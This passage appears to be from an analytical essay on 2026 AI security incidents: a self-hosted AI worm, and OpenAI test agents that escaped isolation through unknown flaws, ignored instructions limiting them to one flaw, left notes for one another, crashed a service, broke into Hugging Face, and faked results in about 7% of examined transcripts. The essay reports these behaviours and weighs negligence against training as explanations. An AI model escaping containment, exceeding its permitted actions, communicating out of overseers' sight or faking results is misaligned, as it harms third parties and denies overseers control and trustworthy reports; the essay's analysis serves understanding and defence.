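The worm depends on its hosts more directly than any ransomware gang does. It can run its model only on machines with a suitable graphics processor (GPU), and infected machines without one must send requests to those that have one. Disconnecting every infected GPU machine would leave the rest without a model to direct them. But each newly infected GPU machine can run its own copy of the model, so defenders would have to find them all. They also couldn't ask an AI company to cut off the worm's access, because the worm doesn't use a company's service.

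Like a botnet, a worm of this kind would do best to leave its GPU machines working normally. But it would have no reason to preserve the owners' files, since the model runs just as well without them. The worm's need for hosts also wouldn't stop the person who released it from letting it spread for a month and then having it wipe everything.

### Three readings of the same events

Kapoor and Narayanan see the 2026 incidents as support for their view that AI's problems become visible while they are still minor. The events at OpenAI fit this view quite well. The agents left notes for one another in May, crashed a service in early July and broke into another company a week later. OpenAI then locked away the model responsible, delayed its largest training runs and made monitoring compulsory for similar tests. But it took these steps only after the agents had harmed someone else. The early problems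 were visible for about six weeks, but nobody at OpenAI with the authority to stop the tests understood what they meant.

Many security professionals consider the Hugging Face attack a case of negligence. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws lessons that predate AI agents, such as isolating whatever executes code and monitoring credentials closely. It treats the intruder's speed and autonomy as new, but not its methods. Schneier asks why the US government isn't prosecuting OpenAI under its computer crime law, and how the case differs from the Morris worm. One of his readers answered that prosecutors could prove Morris's intent, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness. The possibility of prosecution matters for restraint because it gives the developer something to fear, even though the AI agent has no such fear.

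OpenAI made avoidable mistakes, as security professionals say. Hugging Face made some too, including a configuration error that let one stolen credential control several groups of servers. But OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, and they got out through previously unknown flaws. If agents can find new flaws by themselves, isolating them will need several independent layers.

Safety researchers are more worried about why the agents tried to get out, because they expect the same tendencies to do more harm in more capable systems. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, says that unforeseen events like this will become more common. He thinks the model "wasn't malicious" and compares it to a genie that grants badly worded wishes. The comparison fits the agents' training better than their instructions.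 Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt, but METR found that it clearly told the agents to use only the specified flaw. The agents understood their instructions but ignored part of them.

OpenAI's data give this worry some support. Complex cheating and forbidden communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. The training rewarded some of the cheating, so the increase doesn't show that ability itself makes agents behave worse. OpenAI can try to stop rewarding cheating, but persistence will be harder to give up. OpenAI trained it into the model on purpose, and customers want an agent that keeps trying when a job is difficult. Such an agent may also keep trying when the job is impossible.

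These two readings are compatible, because negligence explains why the agents got out and their training helps explain why they tried. But they lead to different expectations about whether better precautions will be enough. The July agents were easy to study because they wrote out their plans and seldom tried to hide them from people. Even so, about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained results the agents had faked. The fakes it found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.
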